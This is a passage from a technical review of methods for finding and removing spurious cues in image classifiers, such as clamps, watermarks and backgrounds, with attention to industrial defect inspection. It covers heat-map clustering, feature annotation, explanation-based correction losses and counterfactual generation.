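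A map of the test image can sometimes also reveal a cue that is missing from it. If a red corner means "sheep", an ordinary corner is evidence for "cow", and a map could highlight it. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a network trained on car pictures with a small white marker in the top left corner. In 92% of pictures without the marker, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map still fell where the marker would have been, compared with 56% for a plain gradient map.

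When a heat map highlights an empty corner, an engineer still has to work out what is missing from it. The Grad-CAM maps in Jia and colleagues' wafer audit also had blobs in the corners regardless of class, so a highlighted corner may mean nothing. Tracing the prediction to training images shows the cue itself, but it requires access to the training data, which a factory that buys a finished model may not have.

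### Planting a mark in inspection images

No reliable test of this kind on industrial defect data seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest is Group 8's *Explainable & Auditable Alloy Defect Detection*, a student project from July 2026. It was written for an MIT Professional Education course and has not been peer reviewed. The students trained a small network to identify six kinds of defect on steel surfaces and put an artificial batch stamp in the corner of every training image of a scratch.

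Removing the stamp from the scratch images did not stop the network from finding 100% of the scratches, because it had learned to recognise both scratches and the stamp. But adding the stamp to images of other defects made the network call 15.6% of them scratches, compared with none before. The obvious check, removing the stamp, would therefore have missed the network's reliance on it.

This network is a poor test of heat maps because it relied on the stamp only weakly. Its score of 0.156 falls between the cut-offs that Adebayo and colleagues used for normal and spurious models. Grad-CAM placed 24.9% of its brightness on the corner with the stamp, which covers 1.2% of the image. Without the same figure for a network trained on unstamped images, we can't tell how much of this reflects reliance on the stamp. Group 8 also didn't ask any reviewers to find the stamp.

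An inspection team could run a more informative version of this test on its own data. It would add a small mark to the defective training images, then train one model on the marked set and a second on the unmarked originals. It would then check the first model by removing the mark from defective test images and adding it to sound ones. If the model calls 180 of 200 sound parts defective once they have the mark, its spurious score is 0.90, and the team knows that a good explanation should reveal the model's reliance on the mark.

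The share of images with the mark affects how hard the test is. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes a classifier for zebras and horses trained with a watermark on some of the zebra pictures. When a quarter of the zebra pictures had the watermark, it changed accuracy by only 3.6%, although the heat maps already ranked it near the top of 12 image regions. At the highest shares, the change reached 50% because the classifier used only the watermark. Marking nearly all the defective images should therefore make a model rely strongly on the mark. Marking a quarter is closer to real cases such as the PASCAL VOC watermark, which appears in about 20% of images.

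The team would then give each reviewer one of the two models without mentioning the mark, and ask which features the model seems to use before asking whether to approve it. The maps for both models should cover the same images, some with the mark and some without. If 12 of 20 reviewers name the mark for the model that relies on it, and 5 of 20 name it for the other model, the detection rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 25%. The 95% confidence interval for that detection rate runs from about 36% to 81%, so a panel this small can identify only large differences between methods. Another group should see the predictions without maps, since many students in the wolf experiment suspected the snow before they saw any maps.

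A good result with a corner stamp is little evidence about lighting or focus, so the team should repeat the test with a slight blur or change in brightness. An anomaly detector has no defective training images, so it needs a different test. The team could mark all the defect-free training images and check whether the detector flags an unmarked defect-free part.

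## Finding spurious features across a dataset with few labels

A classifier that inspects castings can produce thousands of heat maps, more than anyone will look at. Looking may not be enough either, because participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study often failed to reject a model that relied on a spurious cue they didn't suspect. Sorting the maps or images into groups first can help with both problems. A person then has only a few groups to judge, and is more likely to notice a bright corner when fifty maps in a group share it. The evidence so far comes mainly from photographs of everyday objects, faces and birds.

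### Clustering the heat maps

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). SpRAy first computes a map for every image of one class with layer-wise relevance propagation, then shrinks the maps to the same small size, which speeds up the later steps.

The next step treats each map as a point in a graph and links every pair of maps with a weight $w_{ij}$ that measures how similar they are. In its simplest form, the clustering uses the matrix

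$$L = D - W$$

where $W$ contains the weights and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each map's total similarity to the others. If the maps fell into completely separate groups, $L$ would have one eigenvalue of zero for each group. If the groups are only loosely connected, those eigenvalues rise slightly above zero, except for the first, and the next one is much larger. The position of this jump, called the eigengap, suggests how many clusters there are, and the eigenvectors show which maps belong together.

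For example, take two maps that highlight a horse and two that highlight a corner. Suppose the similarity is 1 between maps of the same kind and 0.05 between maps of different kinds. The eigenvalues of $L$ are then 0, 0.2, 2.1 and 2.1, and the jump from 0.2 to 2.1 after the second eigenvalue indicates two clusters. The eigenvector for 0.2 is positive for both horse maps and negative for both corner maps.

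A person then looks at each cluster and decides whether its maps highlight something relevant. Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to the horse classifier from the PASCAL VOC competition and found four clusters. The maps in one cluster highlighted horses and riders, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two clusters highlighted the source tag (the copyright watermark), one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones.

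Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the "horse" prediction, which confirmed the finding. Adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly affected the predictions of a neural network trained for the same task.

That network had a different problem, with its aeroplane class. This is better evidence for SpRAy because the researchers had already inspected the network's maps for all 20 classes without noticing it. SpRAy showed large eigengaps for aeroplanes, and one cluster highlighted the borders of the pictures. The network accepts only square images, so the software had padded the others, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

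At four clusters per class, reviewing all 20 classes would take about 80 judgements for the dataset's 9,963 images. The perturbation tests confirm the cues that SpRAy found, but they can't show how many it missed.

### Judging a network's internal features

People can also judge the features inside a network instead of its maps. *Salient Imagenet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) used the 2,048 outputs of the second-to-last layer of an adversarially robust network, which is trained to give the same answer when an image has small changes designed to mislead it. The features of such networks tend to respond to patterns that people can recognise.

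A feature's importance for a class is its average activity on images the network assigns to that class, multiplied by the weight connecting the feature to the class score. A feature with an average activity of 2 and a weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6 to the class score on average. Singla and Feizi took the five most important features for each of 232 ImageNet classes, 1,160 in all.

For each feature, five paid online workers saw the five images that activated it most, heat maps of where it responded, and versions of the images altered to make it respond more strongly. The workers decided whether the feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. A majority judged 160 features across 93 classes to be spurious. For three classes (space bar, miniskirt and seatbelt), they judged all five features spurious.

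Singla and Feizi then extended these 5,800 judgements to many more images. For each feature, they selected the 65 images from the class with the highest activation and used the feature's heat map as a rough mask of the object or cue. This produced 52,521 images with masks, about nine per judgement.

The transfer is valid only if a feature responds to the same thing in the 65th image as in the first five. To check this, other workers compared the five images that each spurious feature responded to most strongly with the five of the 65 that it responded to least. In 152 of the 160 cases (95%), most workers agreed that the heat maps highlighted the same thing. The check didn't include the 1,000 features judged to be part of the object, so it can't reveal spurious features that the first workers missed.

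Singla and Feizi used the masks to measure how much accuracy a standard network lost when they added noise to a cue. They preferred noise to black patches because the training images contained no black patches. On pictures of drakes (male ducks), the network was 95.4% accurate. Noise on any of the spurious features, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on features of the bird, such as its head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. A mask of the water may receive more noise than a mask of the head, but the trends were similar when the researchers kept the total amount of noise about equal.

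The drake is an extreme case. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some feature of the object. But on average, noise on spurious features lowered the accuracy of four standard networks about as much as noise on the objects did. The tests used the images in which each feature was most active, so accuracy over a whole class would probably fall less.

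### Testing the cue without the object

Adding noise to the water can show that a network uses the water to recognise drakes, but not that the network would mistake empty water for a drake. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for cues strong enough to make a network predict a class by themselves. They also used a robust network, but judged combinations of features instead of single ones.

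Let $\phi(x)$ be the activities in the second-to-last layer for image $x$, and $w_k$ the weights for class $k$. Multiplying them entry by entry gives $\psi_k(x)$, each feature's contribution to the class score. The method applies principal component analysis to these contributions over the training images of the class. This finds the directions $v_l$ in which the contributions vary most. Component $l$ then adds

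$$\alpha_l(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{l,j}\Big)\,\big\langle \psi_k(x)-\bar\psi_k,\; v_l\big\rangle$$

to the class score, where $\bar\psi_k$ is the average contribution for the class. The components add up to the difference between this image's score and the average score.

Suppose a network has two features, one for wings and one for red plastic. In two hummingbird pictures without a bird feeder, the features contribute (6, 1) to the hummingbird score, and in two with a feeder they contribute (4, 5). The scores are therefore 7 and 9, with an average of 8. All the variation is along one component, which runs from more wing to more red plastic. This component adds 1 to the scores of the pictures with a feeder and subtracts 1 from the others, so a person who views the pictures ranked highest on it sees feeders.

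For each component, the software also starts from a plain grey image and changes it to increase $\alpha_l$. If the result looks like a feeder without a bird and the network classifies it as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feeder may be enough to trigger the class. Neuhaus and colleagues kept the ten components per class whose generated images received the highest confidence.

One machine-learning researcher judged these components for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. The researcher marked 337 of the 10,000 components as spurious. A second person checked those 337 and rejected 15, leaving 322 in 233 classes. As with Singla and Feizi's check, nobody reviewed the components that the first person had not marked as spurious.

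The next test used real photographs from OpenImages, another public collection. The researchers ranked its 9 million pictures by how strongly they activated a suspect component, then looked for pictures that contained the cue but not the object. They collected 75 such pictures for each of 100 suspect components, and two people confirmed every picture. These 7,500 pictures form a test set called Spurious ImageNet.

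An image of a feeder without a bird should receive a lower "hummingbird" score than an image of a real hummingbird. The AUC in the table is the probability that such a pair is ranked correctly, averaged over the 100 cues.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on a larger ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |

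For the robust network, an image with only the spurious feature outranks a real example of the class in 37% of pairs. Accuracy is a poor guide to this weakness, since ViT-B is less accurate than the first ConvNeXt-L but less affected by spurious features. Training on the larger ImageNet helps, possibly because it includes some of these features, such as bird feeders, as separate classes.

We can't tell from these figures how often networks mistake a feeder for a hummingbird, because the researchers kept a picture in the test set only if at least two of four chosen networks had already misclassified it. The test set also doesn't measure how many hummingbirds a network would miss if there were no feeder.

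Combining features seems to reveal more than judging them one at a time. Neuhaus and colleagues applied both methods to the network that Singla and Feizi had used. The five most important single features for hummingbirds highlighted similar pictures, and none revealed the feeder. The feeder did show up in the principal components, which must point in different directions.

### Grouping images by what the map highlights

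AttributionScanner, from Xuan, Ono and colleagues (2024), in *AttributionScanner*, groups images without metadata, meaning descriptions such as "water background". It works with the model's features, weighted by a Grad-CAM map. If $F_{ij}$ is the list of features at cell $(i,j)$ and $W_{ij}$ is the map's score there, scaled so that the scores sum to 1, each image gets the description

$$F_W = \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}F_{ij}$$

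If 80% of the map's weight falls on a mouth, the description is mostly about the mouth, wherever it is in the picture. SpRAy would separate mouths in different positions because it compares the maps cell by cell.

The software reduces the descriptions to two dimensions and divides the images into groups, adding more groups until the images in each one are similar enough. It then generates a picture of the pattern shared within each group. An expert looks at this picture and some of the real images and maps, then marks the group as relevant or spurious. The software uses these labels to estimate the probability that nearby groups are relevant or spurious, and the expert can check these estimates.

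Xuan and colleagues tested it on two classifiers. One detected grey hair in CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs, and the other distinguished waterbirds from landbirds in 11,788 pictures. Experts marked five of the 50 face groups and six of the 46 bird groups as spurious. The hair classifier was 98.0% accurate, but in some of the groups where it made no mistakes, the maps highlighted the mouth or eyes instead of the hair. A search for groups with many errors would have missed these groups.

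Before any correction, the bird classifier was 85.7% accurate. Adding noise to the spurious regions lowered its accuracy to 83.0%, and adding noise to the relevant regions lowered it to 82.8%, so the classifier seems to have relied on both about equally. The software used Grad-CAM maps to locate the spurious regions, so if a map was unfaithful, the noise would have been added in the wrong place.

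The evidence for spreading labels is indirect. Retraining the bird classifier with the experts' labels raised its accuracy to 89.6%, and adding the spread labels raised it to 90.4%. The spread labels were therefore useful, but the accuracy gain doesn't show how many of them were wrong. Xuan and colleagues caution that the method assumes relevant and spurious groups lie far apart, which may not hold for a model with many classes.

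Ten machine-learning experts who had not built the system tried it, and all said they would use it again. Their approval is weaker evidence than a detection rate. Both classifiers had spurious features, and the experts already knew that the bird classifier probably relied on backgrounds.

### Removing one token at a time

Vision transformers allow a more direct test than any of these maps. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), Kang, Anzaku and colleagues removed individual image tokens. A transformer can process a shorter list of tokens, so nothing has to replace the removed token. This avoids the problem with the circuit boards, where a blanked-out connector may have looked like a missing one.

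The transformers in the study divide each picture into 196 tokens. Removing token $k$ changes the model's confidence in the correct class from $\hat y$ to $\hat y_{-k}$, and the influence of the token is

$$\Delta_k = \hat y - \hat y_{-k}$$

The main score divides the highest influence outside the object's bounding box by the highest influence inside it. Suppose a model is 90% confident, removing the most influential token on the object lowers its confidence to 86%, and removing a token on a watermark instead lowers it to 80%. The score is then 0.10/0.04 = 2.5. A score above 1 means the most influential token lies outside the box.

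Kang and colleagues applied this to 38,775 ImageNet pictures, after leaving out 11,221 where the box filled nearly the whole image. They compared three transformers with the same structure but different training. On pictures that all three classified correctly, the average score was 0.35 for the model trained with DINO, a method that uses no labels, and 0.64 for the one trained with labels. The third model, which learned by rebuilding missing parts of pictures, scored 0.68. Some of the highest scores came from pictures with watermarks.

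Removing the 20 tokens that token removal ranked as most influential lowered the confidence of the model trained with labels by 0.20 on average, compared with 0.11 for Grad-CAM's top 20. This test favours token removal because it uses the same operation, as was the case for RISE in the wafer audit.

A high score doesn't prove that there is a spurious feature. "Space bar" had one of the three highest class averages for every model, and Singla and Feizi's workers also found only spurious features in this class. But its scores could also be high because ImageNet has a separate class for typewriter keyboards with nearly identical pictures, and because the box for a space bar covers a small part of the keyboard. The researchers looked through several hundred high-scoring images and found misplaced boxes and very small objects as well as real cues. They acknowledge that they haven't tested the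 scores against known spurious features.

The ratio can also be large when neither token matters. If removing the best token inside the box has an effect of 0.0001 and removing the best one outside has an effect of 0.0004, the ratio is 4. Like Lee's test, which replaces single blocks, the method can also miss a cue that covers several tokens.

### The remaining human work

The methods replace a judgement on every map with other kinds of work, some of which can be substantial.

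| Source | What people judge | Amount of human work | What else the method needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapuschkin and colleagues | Clusters of maps | 4 clusters for horses | Somebody to edit images and confirm the cue |
| Singla and Feizi | Single features | 5,800 judgements, plus 800 to check them | A robust network |
| Neuhaus and colleagues | Components of the class score | 10,000 components in 13 hours, plus two people to check 7,500 test images | A robust network and a large pool of other photographs |
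| Xuan and colleagues | Groups of images | Up to 50 groups per model | An expert to verify the spread labels |
| Kang and colleagues | High-scoring images | Several hundred images | A box or mask around the object in every image |

Token removal needs the fewest new judgements only because ImageNet already had bounding boxes. A factory would have to draw them, or use defect masks if it has any. On ImageNet, replacing boxes with exact outlines usually changed the scores by less than 0.05, but the differences were larger for diagonal and thin shapes. A box around a diagonal scratch contains mostly undamaged surface and may also include the spurious cue, so scratches probably need masks.

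A robust network may be a poor choice for finding fine defects. Singla and Feizi's network had learned to ignore changes up to a size of 3, where size is the square root of the summed squared changes in pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. A scratch 30 pixels long and one pixel wide that darkens all three colour channels by 0.3 has a size of $\sqrt{30 \times 3 \times 0.3^2} \approx 2.8$, so training a network this way could teach it to ignore the scratch. Clustering the maps of the factory's existing model avoids this problem.

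### An illustration with castings

In an invented example, a classifier has rejected 2,000 metal castings, and an engineer computes a heat map for each "defective" prediction. She shrinks the maps, clusters them as in SpRAy, and finds an eigengap after the fourth eigenvalue.

| Cluster | Maps | Brightest area | What the engineer sees there |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | Rim | Cracks |
| B | 500 | Bolt hole | Chipped edges |
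| C | 300 | Clamp at lower left | An undamaged clamp |
| D | 300 | Varies | Scratches, dents and some unclear cases |

She looks at ten random maps from each cluster, which means 40 maps in total instead of 2,000. If all ten from cluster C highlight the clamp, she can be 95% confident that at least 74% of the maps in that cluster do. If she looked at twenty and all of them highlighted it, that minimum would rise to 86%. The maps must be a random sample, because the most typical ones would make the cluster look more uniform than it is.

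The highlighting on the clamp may still be an error in the maps, like the corner blobs that Grad-CAM produced for wafers of every class. So the engineer looks for a reason the clamp could predict defects. She finds that a second camera station, which handles mostly suspect castings, has a darker clamp than the first.

She then replaces the dark clamp with the light one in 100 pictures from cluster C, and 70 of the verdicts change to "sound". When she makes the reverse edit in 100 pictures of sound castings, the classifier now rejects 60. Both results show that the clamp affects the verdict. The first also shows that, in those 70 pictures, the rest of the picture was not enough for the classifier to reject the casting, even if the casting was defective.

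The engineer doesn't need defect masks for the pictures, since the clamp is always in the same place. She does need to trust the labels that mark the castings she edits as sound or defective. She also has to recognise that the feature is irrelevant, which is easy for a clamp but harder for a patch of discoloured metal.

### Moving defects, turned parts and rare cues

Real castings may not cluster so neatly. Two scratches in different places produce maps that don't overlap, so in a cell-by-cell comparison they are no more alike than a scratch and a clamp. Scratches will therefore tend to fall into a mixed cluster such as D. This can make a clamp that never moves easier to spot, because it should form a tight cluster that stands out from the scattered defects. But a cue that moves, such as a sticker, can fall into the mixed cluster with the scratches and go unnoticed.

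Differences in pose can also split or scatter the maps of a single spurious feature. The source tag on the horse pictures formed two clusters because its position differed between portrait and landscape pictures. If a spurious mark is cast into the part and the parts lie at random angles, its maps may be too scattered to form any cluster. An engineer could rotate all the maps to a standard pose before clustering them, but this would scatter cues that are fixed to the camera or the tray, such as the clamp, so it makes sense to cluster the maps both with and without this rotation.

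Grouping by features, as AttributionScanner does, depends less on position, but it may put a steel clamp and a steel rim in the same group because they look alike. None of these methods is well suited to a cue without a clear location, such as exposure or focus. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their method may miss cues that a heat map can't display.

Rare cues are probably the hardest to find. Suppose 12 of the 2,000 castings have a sticker that triggers the verdict, and their maps are among the 900 in cluster A. A random sample of ten maps from that cluster has only about a 12% chance of including one. If the engineer makes 50 clusters of 40 maps instead, and all 12 fall into the same one, the chance rises to about 98%, but she has to look at 500 maps instead of 40.

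Experiments with known answers suggest that this limitation is real. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to fail on chosen kinds of image, such as zebras or elephants with people, then tested whether grouping methods could find these failures. The methods grouped images by a network's internal features, not by heat maps, so the results apply only indirectly to SpRAy.

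The best method found 88% of the planted failures in simple computer-generated images but only 48% in photographs, even though the criterion for counting a failure as found was looser for photographs. Most methods did worse on failures that affected a narrower, rarer kind of image, and all of them did worse when a classifier had several failures at once. They often merged separate failures into one group. In a factory, a clamp and a sticker could end up in the same group, and the engineer might notice only the clamp.

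Plumb and colleagues also plotted images from several large datasets in two dimensions. Some known failures appeared as small or oddly shaped clumps that a standard clustering algorithm would be unlikely to find. They suggest letting people draw the groups on the plot, though nobody had yet compared this systematically with automatic clustering.

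## Correcting a model through feedback on its explanations

Once an engineer knows that a classifier relies on a clamp, she has to remove that reliance without damaging what the classifier has learned about cracks. Kauffmann and colleagues could weaken image noise with a blur, but no simple filter removes a clamp and leaves the part intact. The engineer could instead correct the classifier's explanations and retrain it on the corrections. Gramelt, Höfer and Schmid (2024) tried this on weld seams and metal castings in *Interactive Explainable Anomaly Detection for Industrial Settings*.

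### Copies with the irrelevant part changed

Their system builds on CAIPI, a procedure that Teso and Kersting (2019) introduced in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*. CAIPI picks an informative image, often one the model is unsure about, and shows the user the model's prediction with an explanation. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation highlights irrelevant parts of the image, the user marks them.

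For each marked part, the software adds one or more copies of the image to the training set. The copies keep the label, but the marked part gets random values, a different value, or content from other images of the same class. Suppose two copies of an image of a cracked casting differ only in the clamp. Both have the label "defective", so a model whose score depends heavily on the clamp can't fit both well. Random values are probably the safest choice here. If every defective casting has a dark clamp, a clamp copied from another defective casting will also be dark, so the model can still rely on it.

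Teso and Kersting tested CAIPI on small pictures of clothing with a grey patch in one corner. The patch's shade depended on the type of clothing in the training images but was random in the test images. Without corrections, a network was 97.8% accurate on the training images and 48.2% accurate on the test images. Adding one altered copy per correction raised test accuracy to 82.1%, and adding five raised it to 85.8%. The corrections came from a simulated user that always had the patch's correct location.

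### Marking defects on welds and castings

Gramelt and colleagues photographed 413 aluminium plates that an expert prepared for the study: 139 had a correct weld seam, 164 had an irregular one and 110 had none. They also used 1,300 pictures of castings. Their main classifier, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, labels each picture "OK" or "NOK" (not OK).

For the heat maps, they modified RISE, the method based on random masks, because they were concerned that a blacked-out area could itself look like a defect. Their version, InvRISE, averages over the masks that hide a pixel instead of those that show it:

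$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{P[M(\lambda)=0]}\sum_m \big(1-f(I\odot m)\big)\,\bar m(\lambda)\,P[M=m]$$

Here $f$ is the model's confidence in the class, and $\bar m(\lambda)$ is 1 if mask $m$ hides pixel $\lambda$ and 0 otherwise. A pixel is important if hiding it lowers the model's confidence.

InvRISE ranks pixels almost identically to RISE. Suppose that masks hide each pixel completely half of the time, and that the model's average confidence over all masks is 0.8. If the average is 0.9 when a certain pixel is visible, it must be 0.7 when the pixel is hidden. RISE gives that pixel 0.9 and InvRISE gives it 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. For a pixel with averages of 0.82 and 0.78, the values are 0.82 and 0.22. The InvRISE value is 0.6 lower for every pixel, so the ranking is the same. In practice, soft mask edges and random sampling make the maps differ a little. InvRISE also doesn't stop black patches from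 looking like defects, since a model that mistakes them for defects will stay confident whichever pixels are hidden.

The measurements fit this. On castings, the brightest pixel of ResNet-18's map fell on the marked defect in 43.6% of images with RISE and 51.3% with InvRISE. On welds, the figures were 10% and 20%. The weld percentages seem to come from about 20 images, so the doubling may reflect just two more hits. Overlap with the expert's markings was nearly the same for both methods in most comparisons.

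The correction procedure, NearCAIPI, starts with the image that has the least certain prediction. The user checks the prediction and the explanation map, and marks the defect if either is wrong. The software then makes new training images by zooming in or out on the defect, altering the image in other ways, and using photographs of other metal surfaces as background.

If the verdict was wrong, the user also checks two similar pictures. The near hit is the most similar picture with the same label, and the near miss is the most similar one with the other label. For an irregular seam, the near hit might be another irregular seam and the near miss a sound one. The software measures similarity by the cosine between the pictures' features in the network's second-to-last layer. It adds both pictures to the training set, along with zoomed and altered versions, and retrains the classifier after a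 fixed number of interactions.

### What the corrections added

Gramelt and colleagues compared NearCAIPI with four simpler ways of choosing new training images. They began with 211 castings and 135 welds, and allowed 42 and 27 interactions per round, respectively. The averages over all rounds are calculated from their published figures.

| What the method adds | Castings, last round | Castings, average | Welds, last round | Welds, average |
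|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | 82% | 77% | 80% | 76% |
| Uncertain images | 89% | 83% | 75% | 75% |
| Uncertain images, near hits and near misses | 92% | 84% | 83% | 84% |
| Uncertain images and altered versions (CAIPI) | 92% | 83% | 83% | 80% |
| All of these except random images (NearCAIPI) | 93% | 86% | 88% | 85% |

NearCAIPI had the highest accuracy, but most of its advantage doesn't seem to come from correcting explanations. The method in the third row, which uses only labels and no marked defects, averages within one or two points of it. The weld accuracies also differ by multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests a test set of 40 images. NearCAIPI's lead in the last round of the weld experiment would then be two images.

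The feedback came from a simulated user that always replaced the map with the expert's marking, even when a person might have accepted the map. Marking could be a lot of work for real users, because the map's brightest pixel missed the defect in about half of the castings and most of the welds.

The experiment also had no known spurious feature, so it can't show whether NearCAIPI removes one, and the procedure may not be well suited to doing so. Zooming in on a crack can cut a clamp out of the picture, which teaches the classifier that a cracked part is defective even when no clamp is visible, but not that an uncracked part in a clamp is sound. Group 8's steel classifier, for example, didn't need the stamp to find scratches, but the stamp could still mislead it. Near misses could help if some showed a sound part in the same clamp, but the software doesn't search for such pictures.

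### Penalising the gradient

The "right for the right reasons" loss works on the model's gradients instead of adding images. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed it. For image $n$, a mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 where pixel $d$ should be irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. Training minimises

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\right)^2 + \;\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

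The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class. The second penalises the model if a small change to a marked pixel would alter its log-probabilities. The third keeps the weights $\theta_i$ small.

Suppose a picture has three pixels, one on a crack and two on a clamp, and the user has marked the clamp as irrelevant. The model correctly gives "defective" a probability of $p = 0.9$. The decision margin is the score for "defective" minus the score for "sound". With only two classes, the slope of the summed log-probabilities is $(1-2p)$ times the slope of this margin, so the factor here is −0.8.

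| Pixel | Marked irrelevant | Slope of the margin | Slope of the log-probabilities | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crack | 0 | 1.00 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Clamp, left | 1 | −0.50 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Clamp, right | 1 | 0.25 | −0.2 | 0.04 |

The penalty is 0.20 times $\lambda_1$. The first term of the loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.11, so with $\lambda_1 = 1$ the two terms are of similar size, as Ross and colleagues recommend. If retraining cuts the clamp's slopes to a tenth, the penalty falls to about 0.002. The crack can keep its slope of 1 without adding to the penalty. The factor $(1-2p)$ is zero at $p=0.5$, so a two-class model has no penalty on images where it gives both classes equal probability.

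An ordinary network trained on handwritten digits with a grey patch whose shade indicated the digit reached 99.6% accuracy in training, but only 55% in testing, where the shades were random. Ross and colleagues found that the penalty overcame this problem. On Teso and Kersting's clothing pictures, the penalty gave a test accuracy of 85.3%, about the same as CAIPI with five copies.

Unlike CAIPI, the penalty doesn't require anyone to decide how to alter the clamp. But it needs a model with usable gradients, whereas CAIPI works with any model that can be retrained on new images.

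### Diseased leaves on a telltale background

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) applied the penalty to a spurious feature that arose by accident. They photographed discs cut from healthy and infected sugar beet leaves on agar, a nutrient gel. Their hyperspectral camera recorded many wavelengths, including some beyond visible light. A network trained on these images had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 99%.

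The researchers thought this result was suspiciously good. They clustered the network's Grad-CAM maps, much as in SpRAy, and found that it recognised infected leaves by the agar. Measurements confirmed that agar under infected leaves reflected light differently. A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a classification, so the researchers marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant and retrained the network. They applied the penalty to the gradients at the last convolutional layer, which Grad-CAM uses, rather than at the pixels.

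They had no test images without the telltale agar, so they replaced the background with a uniform value in two ways.

| Background in the test images | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original agar | 99% | 95% |
| Average value of the background | 81% | 87% |
| Average value of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

The small loss on the original images is not a concern, because a network that stops using a useful cue should do slightly worse where the cue still works. The gains on the other images are good evidence that the network relies less on the agar. But the corrected network still loses 8 to 13 points when the background changes, either because it still uses the agar to some extent or because the uniform backgrounds look unlike its training images.

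The correction didn't fully work on ordinary colour images. Accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and the maps still showed some use of the background, even though Schramowski and colleagues tried values of $\lambda_1$ from 0.1 to 1,000. They suggest that visible light carries less information about the leaf tissue, so the network has fewer good alternatives to the agar. An inspection model could have the same problem if the defect is barely visible at the camera's resolution.

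### Boxes instead of masks

Feedback can require many annotations. In the clothing test, the simulated user corrected every training image. Far fewer annotations can be enough if training uses them often. In a test on tiny coloured images, Ross and colleagues needed about 1,000 annotated examples to make a network switch from one rule to another. When every training step included some annotated examples, they needed only 50, or 0.2% of the data.

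In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao, Böhle and colleagues tested cheaper annotations on everyday photographs, using bounding boxes instead of exact outlines. They measured localisation by the share of a map's positive evidence that falls inside the box, much as Dreyer and colleagues' context score measures the share outside the object. Their Energy loss trains the model to increase the share inside the box directly. They compared it with the L1 loss, which pushes the map to be bright everywhere inside the box and dark outside.

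Training with boxes on only 1% of the PASCAL VOC training images (25 images) raised the share of evidence inside the boxes by up to 23 percentage points and lowered F1 by 0.3 points. Boxes on 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes on all of them. Enlarging the boxes by up to 50% hardly affected models trained with the Energy loss. Models trained with the L1 loss got worse, because that loss also rewards evidence from the extra background inside the box.

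Focusing on the object generally made the models less accurate, because the surroundings were still useful clues in the test photographs. Some models did improve, by up to 1.4 points in F1.

Guidance should help more when the surroundings change, and Rao and colleagues tested this with birds. In training, every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land, but the test images mixed them. Boxes on 1% of the training images had these effects:

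| Training | Accuracy, waterbirds on land | Accuracy, all birds |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 43.4% | 68.7% |
| L1 loss | 51.1% | 69.5% |
| Energy loss | 56.1% | 71.2% |

A few boxes reduced the models' reliance on backgrounds but didn't come close to removing it. The best guided models still misclassified 44% of waterbirds on land. A factory might do better with more boxes, but it would have to test this on its own parts. A box also can't exclude a spurious feature inside it, such as a chalk mark a worker has drawn around each crack.

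### Generating the missing examples

If every defective part in the training data sits in a dark clamp, no real picture shows the model that the clamp is irrelevant, so Bender and colleagues generate pictures that do. Their method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), uses a diffusion model (a type of image generator) to alter a picture until the classifier's prediction changes. The alterations should be small and keep the picture realistic.

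A judge, called a teacher, then compares the new picture with the original. If the relevant feature has changed, the new label is right. If it hasn't, the classifier has responded to something irrelevant, and the picture is added to the training set with its original label. In one test, a copyright tag was correlated with smiling. At first, the generator changed the classifier's prediction from "serious" to "smiling" by changing the tag. The face was still serious, so the picture was added to the training set as a serious face with the "wrong" tag. After retraining, the generator had to change the expression instead.

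Bender and colleagues averaged accuracy over four groups, made up of each of the two classes with and without the cue. In the first four tasks below, they used 1,000 images, and the cue correlated very strongly with the label (0.96 on their scale). In the last task, 18% of the images went against the pattern.

| Task | Spurious feature | Original | Best other method | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
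| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Sex | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue samples | Hospital | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Type of ovarian follicle | Size | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

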